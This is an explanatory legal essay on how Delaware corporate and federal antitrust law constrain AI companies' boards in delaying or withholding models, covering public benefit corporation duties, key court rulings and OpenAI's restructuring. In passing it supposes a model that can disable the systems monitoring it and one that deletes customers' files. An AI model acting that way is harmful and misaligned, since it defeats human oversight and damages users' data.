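The leading Delaware decision on giving up profit concerns craigslist, a classified ads website that charged for only a few kinds of ad, such as job listings in some cities. The auction company eBay bought 28.4% of craigslist's stock in 2004, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. Craig Newmark, the founder, and James Buckmaster, the chief executive, owned the rest and controlled the board. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men worried that eBay would one day buy shares from their heirs and run craigslist for profit. In 2008 they adopted a rights plan, a takeover defense that threatens to dilute any shareholder whose stake crosses a set limit. The plan prevented eBay from selling its stake as a single block.

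Chancellor Chandler cancelled the rights plan in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). He said that he admired the two men's wish to serve communities, but they had chosen a for-profit corporation and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, so they had to promote the company's value for all its shareholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. Directors may not use a rights plan to defend a strategy that openly refuses to seek value for shareholders.

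Newmark and Buckmaster lost even though they held most of the votes. By the same reasoning, Zuckerberg's voting majority at Meta does not entitle him to run the company as a charity while other people own its stock.

The two men had also staggered the board's elections, which took away eBay's power to elect a director on its own. Chandler upheld that change under the business judgment rule because the board had a rational reason to keep a competitor out of its confidential discussions. He had judged the rights plan by the stricter test for takeover defenses, which requires directors to prove that they faced a real threat and responded reasonably. Delaying a model is not a takeover defense, so a court would normally apply the business judgment rule to the delay.

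### How an ordinary board can justify a delay

Chandler explained that under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a rational belief that charity, higher wages or a particular company culture will ultimately benefit shareholders. He said such policies "must lead at some point to value for stockholders" but set no deadline.

The Delaware Supreme Court had already held in *Paramount Communications v. Time* (1990) that directors need not abandon a considered long-term plan for a short-term profit. Time's board had turned down $200 a share in cash from Paramount because it expected a combination with Warner to be worth more in the long run.

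An AI company's board can usually meet this standard. A model that deletes customers' files could cost the company more in refunds and lost contracts than a three-month delay would. Zuckerberg made a similar argument when he defended Meta's delay of its Muse model.

Permanently refusing to sell a profitable model is harder to justify than delaying its release, though a board could still argue that one disaster would ruin the company. The directors would breach their duty if they recorded that shareholders would permanently lose money and that they were doing it only for humanity's sake. Whether a release decision is a breach can therefore depend on the reason the board gives. Inventing a reason would not protect the directors, because a shareholder who found private messages contradicting it would have evidence of bad faith, which an exculpation clause does not cover.

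Directors have less freedom when they sell control of the company. *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986) requires them to seek the best price reasonably available to shareholders. If an ordinary AI company put itself up for sale, its board could not accept a lower cash bid just because the bidder had a better safety record.

### What the PBC statute allows

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter changes the duties of directors at companies of that type. Section 362 requires such a company's charter to name at least one specific public benefit, defined as a positive effect, or a "reduction of negative effects," on people or interests other than shareholders as such. Preventing a disaster fits that definition. Section 365(a) then requires the board to balance the named benefit with the interests of shareholders and of the people the company's conduct affects.

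Delaware's public benefit corporation statute requires Anthropic's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter, but it doesn't set the weight of each. The directors may therefore record in the minutes that they are delaying a model to protect the public, even though the delay will cost shareholders money. Directors of an ordinary corporation would also need to claim that the delay had a business advantage.

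Section 365(b) treats directors of a public benefit corporation who give up profit to slow down or withhold a model as having met their fiduciary duties if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." This test closely resembles the business judgment rule, except that a sensible person may approve a public benefit corporation's decision for reasons other than shareholders' returns.

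The courts' lenient test would also protect Anthropic's directors if they studied a model's dangers and then released it because they valued the revenue and the medical research it would support. People outside the company could not challenge the decision, however badly it affected them, because the directors owe them no duty under section 365(b).

Directors would have more difficulty if they had not balanced competing interests at all. A board that approved a release after seeing only sales forecasts would struggle to show that it had made an informed decision about the people at risk. Even then, shareholders would be unlikely to collect damages. Under Section 365(c), if a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance is neither bad faith nor disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise, so an ordinary exculpation clause covers it. Owning shares does not by itself create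 a conflict. A company that wanted its promise to have more force could put a stricter rule in its charter.

Section 366 also requires a PBC to tell its shareholders, at least once every two years, what goals the board has set for the public benefit, how it measures progress and how well the company has done. The company need not publish this statement unless its charter or bylaws require it. The board chooses its own measures, so an AI developer's board could, for example, count serious incidents or published safety papers.

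OpenAI is also a PBC, but a special rule on safety and security decisions changes the balance there.

### How much stock a plaintiff needs

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company's stock trades on a national exchange, they must own either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

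At a value of about $1.3 trillion, 2% of Anthropic is worth $26 billion, more than almost any investor could commit to a lawsuit. But because Anthropic is listed on Nasdaq, shareholders can instead qualify to sue with $2 million of shares. That is about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83, or about 17,900 at the first-day opening price of $111.50. Shareholders may combine their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each could have met the requirement at the offering price.

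OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so only the 2% test applies. At the company's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, a plaintiff would need about $25 billion of stock. If OpenAI lists, the threshold will drop to $2 million.

The minimum shareholding applies only to suits over how directors balanced profit against other interests. A shareholder who accuses Anthropic's directors of ignoring red flags, or a buyer who says the prospectus was misleading, does not need to own $2 million of stock. A plaintiff who meets the minimum still faces the usual obstacles in a derivative suit.

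### The first court decision on balancing

Delaware created public benefit corporations (PBCs) in 2013, but the Court of Chancery did not rule on their directors' duties until July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower ran short of cash in early 2025, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and two of its largest lenders then gained control of the company through a financing deal. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the plaintiffs accepted that the board committee that examined the deal was independent and disinterested, but alleged that it had breached its fiduciary duties and that the lenders had helped it do so.

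The court held that the *Revlon* duty to seek the best price does not apply to a PBC's directors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) says that under the ruling these directors "can and must" balance the three interests. If Anthropic's board sold control of the company, it could therefore consider a buyer's safety record along with the price.

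The court then dismissed every claim because the plaintiffs had not alleged facts that overcame the protection of section 365(b). Fenwick, another law firm, explains that the court left open whether judges should sometimes ask if the balance itself was reasonable, at least when a PBC sells control. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), the court suggested that the committee's process would have passed that test too.

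A Delaware court has decided a case about balancing, but not how much weight safety or any other public benefit should receive. No court appears to have ruled on a PBC that gave up revenue to protect the public. *Drakes Landing* involved a struggling company that needed money, and a judge might scrutinize a profitable one more closely if it turned down tens of billions of dollars. Still, the statute's wording does not distinguish between large and small sacrifices.

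Since the ruling, the law firm Akerman has advised PBC boards to record in their minutes how they considered each of the three interests. It also credits the committee's use of its own lawyers and financial adviser. For a decision about releasing a model, the equivalent would be an outside evaluation of the model and an estimate of what a delay would cost. Those records would help the directors in court, but could help a shareholder who sues if they showed that the board had ignored the evaluation.

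### Losses outside the company

Directors need not protect shareholders' other investments, so they will sometimes release a model that those shareholders would rather delay. James McRitchie challenged this rule in his suit against Meta's directors. He pointed out that large institutions with investments across the economy owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. He alleged that Meta pursued users' attention in ways that harmed teenagers' mental health and public debate, and that it considered harm to society only when that harm threatened Meta.

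In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the suit even though he had to assume at that stage that its factual allegations were true. He agreed that companies profit by leaving costs to others, as a factory does when it pollutes, but called corporate law "the wrong tool for the job." If Delaware tried to regulate such harm through directors' duties, companies that disliked the result could incorporate elsewhere. He also noted that directors who served diversified investors might harm the public, because an investor who owns shares in every company in an industry may earn more if the companies all produce less and charge more.

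These invented figures show how large the gap can be. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, and a delay would cost it $5 billion but reduce by 0.1 percentage point the chance of an event that would destroy the company and another $50 trillion of value elsewhere.

| Invented figures | The company | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost if the event happens | $1.5 trillion | $51.5 trillion |
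| Expected gain from a 0.1-point lower chance | $1.5 billion | $51.5 billion |
| Cost of the delay | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Net result of waiting | $3.5 billion loss | $46.5 billion gain |

A board that considered only the company would release the model, because a delay would cover its cost to the company only if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe by at least a third of a percentage point. If the board counted everyone's losses, a reduction of about one-hundredth of a point would be enough. If just a fifth of the losses outside the company fell on the shareholders' other investments, the delay would leave the shareholders $6.5 billion better off as a group, but under *McRitchie* the directors owe them no duty to consider that gain.

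Liability for the damage would not close this gap, because the event would already make the company's shares worthless. The threat of lawsuits does more to prevent accidents that the company could survive and pay for.

No board will have numbers this exact. That uncertainty lets the directors of an ordinary corporation wait, because they can reasonably believe that the danger to the company is larger or that customers will reward caution. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) makes a related point in its title and raises the concern that Laster's broad wording obscured boards' freedom. But if the directors accept the invented estimates and see no other benefit to shareholders from waiting, *eBay* requires them to release the model. A PBC's directors could take the $50 trillion into account and wait.

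An ordinary corporation can also change its directors' duties through its charter. Laster described several ways to do this and drafted sample clauses. A charter could limit the company to businesses that do not profit at the expense of the wider economy, and a shareholder could ask a court to declare acts outside that limit void. At Meta, the board would have to propose such an amendment, and Zuckerberg has enough votes to approve it.

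### Would stopping alone help?

Executives often answer that if a company stops alone, its rivals will take the lead. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model a month later, the cautious company has lost customers and the public is no safer. The public could even be worse off if the competitor is less careful.

Anthropic takes a version of this position. According to thezvi's reading of its S-1, the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but wants any broader slowdown to cover the whole industry. It had already withdrawn a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop," which means using AI to improve AI. Amodei gave this same process as his first reason for slowing down. Investors have therefore bought shares in a company that considers the process dangerous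 but believes it must not fall behind its rivals in pursuing it.

Anthropic also faces financial pressure. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the hypothetical delay would cost slightly less than a month's revenue. It has also promised to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is roughly $4 billion to $5 billion a month, whether or not it has a new model to sell. But it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford a short delay.

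The argument from rivals is sound only if they would undo nearly all the benefit of a delay. Suppose, in the invented example, that a competitor's release restores four-fifths of the danger that the delay removed. Waiting then reduces the chance of disaster by only 0.02 percentage points, but the expected gain to society is still $10.3 billion, about twice the $5 billion cost. Rivals would have to undo more than 90% of the benefit for waiting to be a net loss to society. Some of the $5 billion would also go to the competitor as extra sales, so society would lose less than the company that waited.

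The case for a delay also depends on its purpose. If a company finds that its model can disable the systems that monitor it, a month spent on a repair removes that flaw whatever anyone else does. A company with a two-month lead can use some of that time for testing without falling behind. The argument that competitors will go ahead anyway is much stronger against a long halt to research, since they would keep improving during it.

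Anthropic does sometimes hold back products unilaterally. According to its draft filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, it chose not to develop commercially attractive image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic may have given up little profit by skipping image generators, since it preferred to use its computers for something else. In the filing, it warns shareholders that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term, a warning that the directors of an ordinary corporation could hardly give.

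A court would accept the fear of losing to rivals as a rational reason to release a model, whether the developer is an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation. That fear does not oblige directors to keep racing, and it does not excuse breaking the law. But every developer can give the same reason by pointing to the others. Strine compares such competition to a badly refereed soccer game, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half. He adds that large investors press managers for quick returns, so he doubts that companies will restrain themselves without rules that bind them all.

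### May competitors agree to slow down?

The companies could avoid the problem by slowing down together, but antitrust law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn an agreement among competitors to limit output without asking whether it had good effects. They judge most other agreements by weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. An agreement not to train models above a certain size, or to release no more than one a year, would resemble a limit on output.

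A safety purpose is not a defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price for projects. It argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The US Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI developers would be making a very similar argument if they blamed competition for unsafe models.

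Agreements to slow down a technology have also led to government action. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled by accepting a ban on such agreements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Unlike the carmakers, who held back technology that would have helped the public, AI developers would be holding back something they consider dangerous. That might persuade a prosecutor not to bring a case, but customers could still sue and recover three times their losses. Executives who join a secret cartel can go to prison for up to ten years, although criminal charges over a published safety agreement would be unlikely.

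Other steps carry much less antitrust risk. Each company may decide for itself to slow down after watching what the others do, because the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies only to agreements. Companies can jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all. They can usually share information about security flaws and develop common tests, as long as they do not also share prices or product plans. The promises in the White House Accord raise fewer antitrust problems than an agreement to limit the pace of development would. The companies could face antitrust trouble if they also agreed not to release any model until a common evaluator approved it. A court might accept that agreement as a safety standard, or might find that competitors were using the evaluator to delay one another's products.

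Even proposing a deal is legally risky for an executive. The Federal Trade Commission, which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, treats an invitation to collude as unlawful even if no one accepts. In 2010 it accused the truck-rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. Amodei's essay would be much harder to challenge, because it discussed public policy and asked for government support where the law made cooperation difficult. A private message from him to Altman offering to delay Claude if OpenAI delayed its next model would be far riskier. PBC status would not protect either company, since a public benefit in a charter creates no exception to federal law.

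Existing law offers several kinds of relief:

- **A letter from the Justice Department.** Companies can describe a plan and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. A favorable answer does not bind private plaintiffs.
- **Registration of joint research or standards work.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts weigh the benefits of registered projects and limits private plaintiffs to their actual losses. It does not generally cover an agreement to restrict each member's separate research.
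- **The Defense Production Act.** The president can authorize voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and those who follow an approved agreement gain a defense against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Congress could go further by setting the pace of AI development itself or by exempting agreements to slow down from antitrust law if a regulator has approved them. Neither Congress nor the antitrust agencies appear to have given AI developers such protection.

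## What power do investors have in OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit?

OpenAI's investors have never had the right to choose its directors. They have still obtained much of what they wanted, because the company depends on their money, Microsoft's computers and employees who own its stock. But on safety and security, its charter now forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests.

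### The company with capped returns

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." It relied on donations, and its directors chose their own successors. Musk left the board in 2018.

OpenAI's directors soon concluded that donations would not pay for the research they planned. In 2019 they moved the business and its staff into a for-profit subsidiary, which could sell stakes to investors, and Microsoft put in the first $1 billion. The nonprofit's board kept full control of the subsidiary. Its directors' only obligation was apparently to carry out the nonprofit's mission, according to Fried and Reiter (2026) in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*.

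The subsidiary also capped investors' returns at a multiple of their investment, up to 100 times. An investor with a 100-fold cap who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that a hundredfold return on that sum would be $1.3 trillion, so a cap that high would limit Microsoft's profit only if OpenAI became one of the world's largest companies. OpenAI's latest valuation is $1.25 trillion.

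The company warned investors that they could lose everything and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation." It added that it was hard to say what role money would play once artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. OpenAI defined AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and promised that licenses for it would benefit the nonprofit and humanity rather than investors. These terms helped the nonprofit keep its tax exemption and left investors little ground to complain if the board later sacrificed their returns to the mission.

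### The dismissal of Altman in November 2023

The nonprofit's board had six members in November 2023. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was chair, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the RAND Corporation.

At noon on November 17, the other directors except Brockman told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and director. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did.

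Press reports traced the decision to fire Altman partly to worries that he was commercializing products too fast and telling the board too little. The directors learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Fried and Reiter caution that safety may not have been the real reason, and that the directors may simply have disliked him.

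Microsoft publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI while privately pressing for Altman's return. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for his return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission." That reply had a legal basis, because the board owed its duties to a charitable purpose and not to the investors.

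On November 19 the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees in a memo that it stood by its decision. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team. By the next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

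The board gave in on November 22. Altman became chief executive again, and every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, a right it gave up in 2024 amid antitrust concerns. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

Staff who threaten to quit usually risk their income, but Microsoft had assured all of OpenAI's employees of jobs, which gave their threat its force. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power. Earlier that year, Altman had told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work.

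Employees also had money at stake. They had few chances to sell their OpenAI stock, and outside investors were about to buy some of it. After the board dismissed Altman, investors began to pull out of such purchases and considered valuing their own OpenAI stakes at zero. Employees had reason to fear that their stock would be worth nothing if the board did not reinstate him. After he returned, Thrive completed a purchase in February 2024 that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Stock worth $1 million at the earlier valuation was now worth roughly $2.8 million.

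The investors therefore reversed the board's decision in five days, without having a vote on it or filing a lawsuit. Their money was probably not the only cause. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the board never explained its decision well enough to win them over. A board with better evidence and a clearer explanation might have kept more of its staff.

### The 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock and no cap on returns. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder without control. Investors had pushed for such a change. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, made about half of a planned $40 billion investment conditional on the end of the capped structure.

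The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it mainly operates, could have gone to court to stop the deal. They supervise charities in their states, and a charity may not simply hand valuable rights to private investors. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

In February 2025, Musk led a group that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, which Altman promptly rejected. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* noted that the bid might raise the fair price that the nonprofit should receive for giving up its rights. Press reports in January had put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. It eventually received stock worth about $130 billion, though nobody has shown how much of the increase was due to Musk's bid.

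OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the operating company became OpenAI Group PBC. The table below draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which compares the new structure with the old one.

| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on investors' returns | Yes | No | No |
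| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints every director; must approve safety and security decisions |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Yes, on safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

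The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in return for not opposing the deal. The California Attorney General (2025) set out his terms in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's issued a formal statement. The main conditions, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them, are these:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
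- The company has the same mission as the Foundation, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.
- On safety and security, the company's directors consider only that mission.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt a release.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI gives the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

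California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that the concessions would keep charitable assets in use for their intended purpose.

At the time of the deal, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft owned 27%, and other investors and current and former employees owned 47%. OpenAI has since raised money by selling new stock, so these percentages have probably fallen for anyone who has not bought more. The stakes have still risen in value. In October 2025, the Foundation's stake was valued at $130 billion, which implied that the whole company was worth $500 billion, and the latest valuation is two and a half times that.

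The Foundation controls OpenAI with a 26% stake, an arrangement that an expert quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) called unusual. Its control comes from a special class of stock. Fried and Reiter read the company's charter as giving the Foundation a majority of the votes in director elections as long as it owns one share of that class. New investors can dilute its share of the profits but not its power to choose the board. The Foundation can also veto some major transactions and asset sales, as well as changes to the company's stated public benefit.

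However, the Foundation holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. At that price, the company would be worth about $5 trillion, ignoring new stock. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favoring speed where the public would benefit from caution.

### The mission-only rule

Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance profit against other interests. OpenAI's charter makes an exception for "safety and security issues," on which directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" besides the mission. The attorneys general define these issues to include everything that the Safety and Security Committee does or decides.

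Suppose delaying a model for three months to repair it would cost OpenAI $5 billion. Anthropic's directors would have to weigh such a loss before accepting it, but OpenAI's are not allowed to consider it and should ask only whether the delay serves the mission. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this rule the most important of the 20 concessions, largely because of what it stops directors from considering.

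The rule gives directors more discretion than its wording suggests. It bars them from considering what shareholders would gain but lets them consider what the mission needs, and OpenAI has long said that the mission needs a great deal of money. A director could argue that the $5 billion would pay for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful company take the lead. A board that wanted to release the model could reach the same result as a profit-seeking board and record only mission-related reasons. An outsider would find it hard to prove that the directors were really thinking about the share price.

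It is also unclear which issues count as "safety and security" issues. Fried and Reiter expect such issues to arise in many AI projects, which would let directors ignore profit in much of the business. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering other decisions in which money and mission conflict, such as lobbying. Under the charter, a campaign against an AI safety law might count as an ordinary business matter, even though it could affect public safety more than delaying one model would.

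The attorneys general required OpenAI to use the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, in pursuing its mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Shareholders could then own a company that is helping a rival. However, *Not For Private Gain* points out that this promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, the legal document that binds the company, so nobody could easily force OpenAI to keep it.

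### What can an investor do if the rule costs money?

An investor who loses money because directors put safety first has almost no legal claim. The investors bought their stock subject to the charter, under which directors who follow the mission-only rule satisfy their fiduciary duties, and neither they nor the officers have "any liability whatsoever" for doing so.

Investors could challenge the rule that orders directors to ignore shareholders' interests. A charter may not contradict the PBC statute, and investors could argue that this rule contradicts the statute's balancing requirement. OpenAI seems to have anticipated this argument, because its charter introduces the rule with the words "having considered the appropriate balance," as if the company had already done the balancing. No court appears to have decided whether that is enough to satisfy the statute. Even winning would gain investors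 little, since the ordinary balancing test already allows directors to put safety well ahead of profit.

While OpenAI remains unlisted, Microsoft could meet the 2% minimum holding required to sue over how the directors balance competing interests, but most investors could not. Directors without a conflict of interest would not owe damages anyway, because the charter contains an exculpation clause.

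The investor would have a better case if safety was only a pretext for the decision. Suppose the directors cancel a profitable model and cite its dangers, but their messages show that they wanted to help a competitor in which two of them had invested. The charter protects directors who comply with the rule, but these directors would have used the rule to hide their disloyalty. Investors can also sue for fraud if OpenAI misled them when it sold them stock, because the federal ban on securities fraud covers private sales too.

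As controlling shareholder, the Foundation may also owe duties to the other shareholders. Fried and Reiter doubt that these duties would restrain it much. When the Foundation blocks a product on safety grounds, it is doing what the company's charter requires its directors to do.

Investors have one voting right that they lacked before 2025. Holders of two-thirds of the stock that the Foundation does not own can remove up to one-third of the directors in any 12 months. If each share carried one vote, Microsoft's 27% stake in October 2025 gave it about 36% of these votes. The other investors and employees could not have reached two-thirds without Microsoft, which would have needed the holders of nearly half of their shares to join it. Stock issued since then may have changed these figures.

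Even a successful vote to remove directors would achieve little by itself, because the Foundation fills the empty seats. Fried and Reiter conclude that the power is weak. Not For Private Gain takes it more seriously, since shareholders could use it to remove the directors most devoted to the mission. The threat of removal could influence a director who wants to keep the seat, though the Foundation could replace a removed director with someone just as cautious.

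Investors have more power before they invest than afterward. SoftBank did not need a vote to end the cap on returns, because it could withhold billions of dollars that OpenAI wanted. An investor who dislikes the mission-only rule can make a similar demand in the next financing, but OpenAI can't grant it without going back to the attorneys general.

### Who can enforce the rule if the Foundation does not?

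The public is harder to protect when the Foundation lets the company put profit first. Most of the Foundation directors who would have to object also sit on the company's board, so they would be objecting to their own decisions. Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that even conscientious directors can consistently keep their duties to the two organizations separate. The attorneys general responded by requiring annual training for directors who serve on both boards.

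Members of the public cannot sue. In a nonprofit, usually only a director or the state attorney general can enforce the directors' duties, and Delaware does not let donors enforce them. A shareholder of the company might try to enforce the charter, but shareholders rarely bring suits that would reduce their own profits.

That leaves the two attorneys general. As supervisors of charities, they can challenge the Foundation's directors for neglecting the mission, for instance by keeping company directors who disregard safety or by allowing a dangerous release for commercial reasons. They can also go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions on which they agreed not to oppose the recapitalization.

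The agreements help the attorneys general monitor OpenAI. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet with their staff twice a year, and senior company executives at least quarterly. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the Foundation's rights, and the attorneys general may hire experts at OpenAI's expense to study the transaction.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom." But the attorneys general's offices have many other duties, and a lawyer at a quarterly meeting depends on what the executives choose to say. A state official would also hesitate to tell a court that an AI model is too dangerous when the company's own safety committee has approved it. The attorneys general can more easily act on a visible breach, such as a board without enough independent directors, than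 on a poor judgment about risk.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk tried to enforce the original mission himself. In early 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in California state court, alleging that they had broken a founding agreement to develop AI for the public's benefit. He dropped that case in June and filed a similar one in federal court in August, alleging that the defendants had betrayed the nonprofit's mission by working with Microsoft to make money from OpenAI's technology.

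Musk sued as a founder and donor who had given about $38 million, not as an investor. In January 2026 his lawyers claimed that the defendants had wrongfully gained up to $134 billion. OpenAI denied that it had made the promises he described, argued that he had sued too late, and pointed out that he now owned a competing AI company.

A federal jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026. Former board members had testified that Altman misled them (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

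The verdict was good news for OpenAI's investors, because a donor's lawsuit could have disrupted the structure they had invested in. It did not decide whether the company is meeting the October 2025 conditions. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so they can still bring their own.

### Do investors and employees wear the mission down?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for a company's gradual loss of its social commitments under market pressure. They had listed companies in mind. A bidder might offer a high price for a clean company, planning to raise its profits by polluting. Small shareholders may dislike the pollution, but each sells, knowing that their own shares will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to avoid such a takeover therefore start polluting before a bidder appears.

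*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts the theory to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had protected their boards from shareholders, but they also paid employees and suppliers in stock. The article calls them "superstakeholders," who want profit as shareholders do and can also cripple the company by withdrawing scarce skills or computing power. Even a board that answers to no shareholder can lose its researchers to a competitor. On this account, the events of November 2023 were a conflict between a board with legal authority and the people who could make that authority ineffective.

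The article considers two ways of paying employees that would reduce the pressure. A company could give them more stock if it met safety goals and less if accidents occurred, but it would need a reliable measure of safety, and a danger might appear only years after the stock had vested. It could instead pay them in cash borrowed from investors who accept a low return on condition that the company keeps its mission. The article argues that there are probably too few such investors to fund an AI developer, and concludes that the public should not leave catastrophic risks to corporate governance.

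The main reply is that the Foundation still appoints every director of the company. This closes off the route that Hart and Zingales described, because a bidder who bought every share on the market would still not control OpenAI's board. The mission-only rule also gives directors a more explicit legal answer to investors than the 2023 board had. The article appeared before the attorneys general rejected OpenAI's original plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost control, and its theory left little room for public officials who could block such a plan.

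But the nonprofit already had full power to appoint directors in November 2023, and that did not save the board. The power lets the nonprofit choose directors, but it can't keep engineers from leaving. Gioino writes that Altman selected the current board. If so, the Foundation could use its appointment power exactly as the charter provides and still never challenge management. Fried and Reiter worry instead that directors who answer to no one may harm both investors and the mission.

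The changes since 2019 support part of the drift argument. Investors got rid of the cap on their returns. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI. The nonprofit's right to put the mission before profit now covers only safety and security. However, investors did not get control of the board, and the attorneys general did much more to prevent that than the nonprofit did.

The comparison with 2023 also has limits. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatened every employee's future at once. A month's delay to fix a specific flaw would harm employees much less, and some would probably support it. A permanent ban on OpenAI's most profitable model would better test whether the Foundation can withstand pressure from investors and employees.

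### What would a stock market listing change?

Altman said on the day of the recapitalization that a stock market listing was "the most likely path" for the company because of how much capital it would need, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). OpenAI now hopes to list in 2027.

If OpenAI listed its shares on a stock exchange, the Foundation would still elect the directors through its special class of stock, so a listing alone would not give investors control. Exchanges usually require most of a company's directors to be independent. They exempt companies with a majority holder of this kind, but OpenAI would still need a majority of independent directors because the attorneys general separately required it. The company's board decides which directors count as independent.

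If OpenAI went public, investors could sue and sell their shares more easily. The minimum holding needed to sue over how directors balance shareholders' interests against the company's public benefit would fall to $2 million of stock, and buyers in the offering could sue over errors in the prospectus. Shareholders who thought the board too cautious could sell within seconds. Employees would no longer depend on an occasional private sale, so a board decision could not threaten their only chance to cash out, as one did in 2023. But they would see how each delay affected their wealth the same day.

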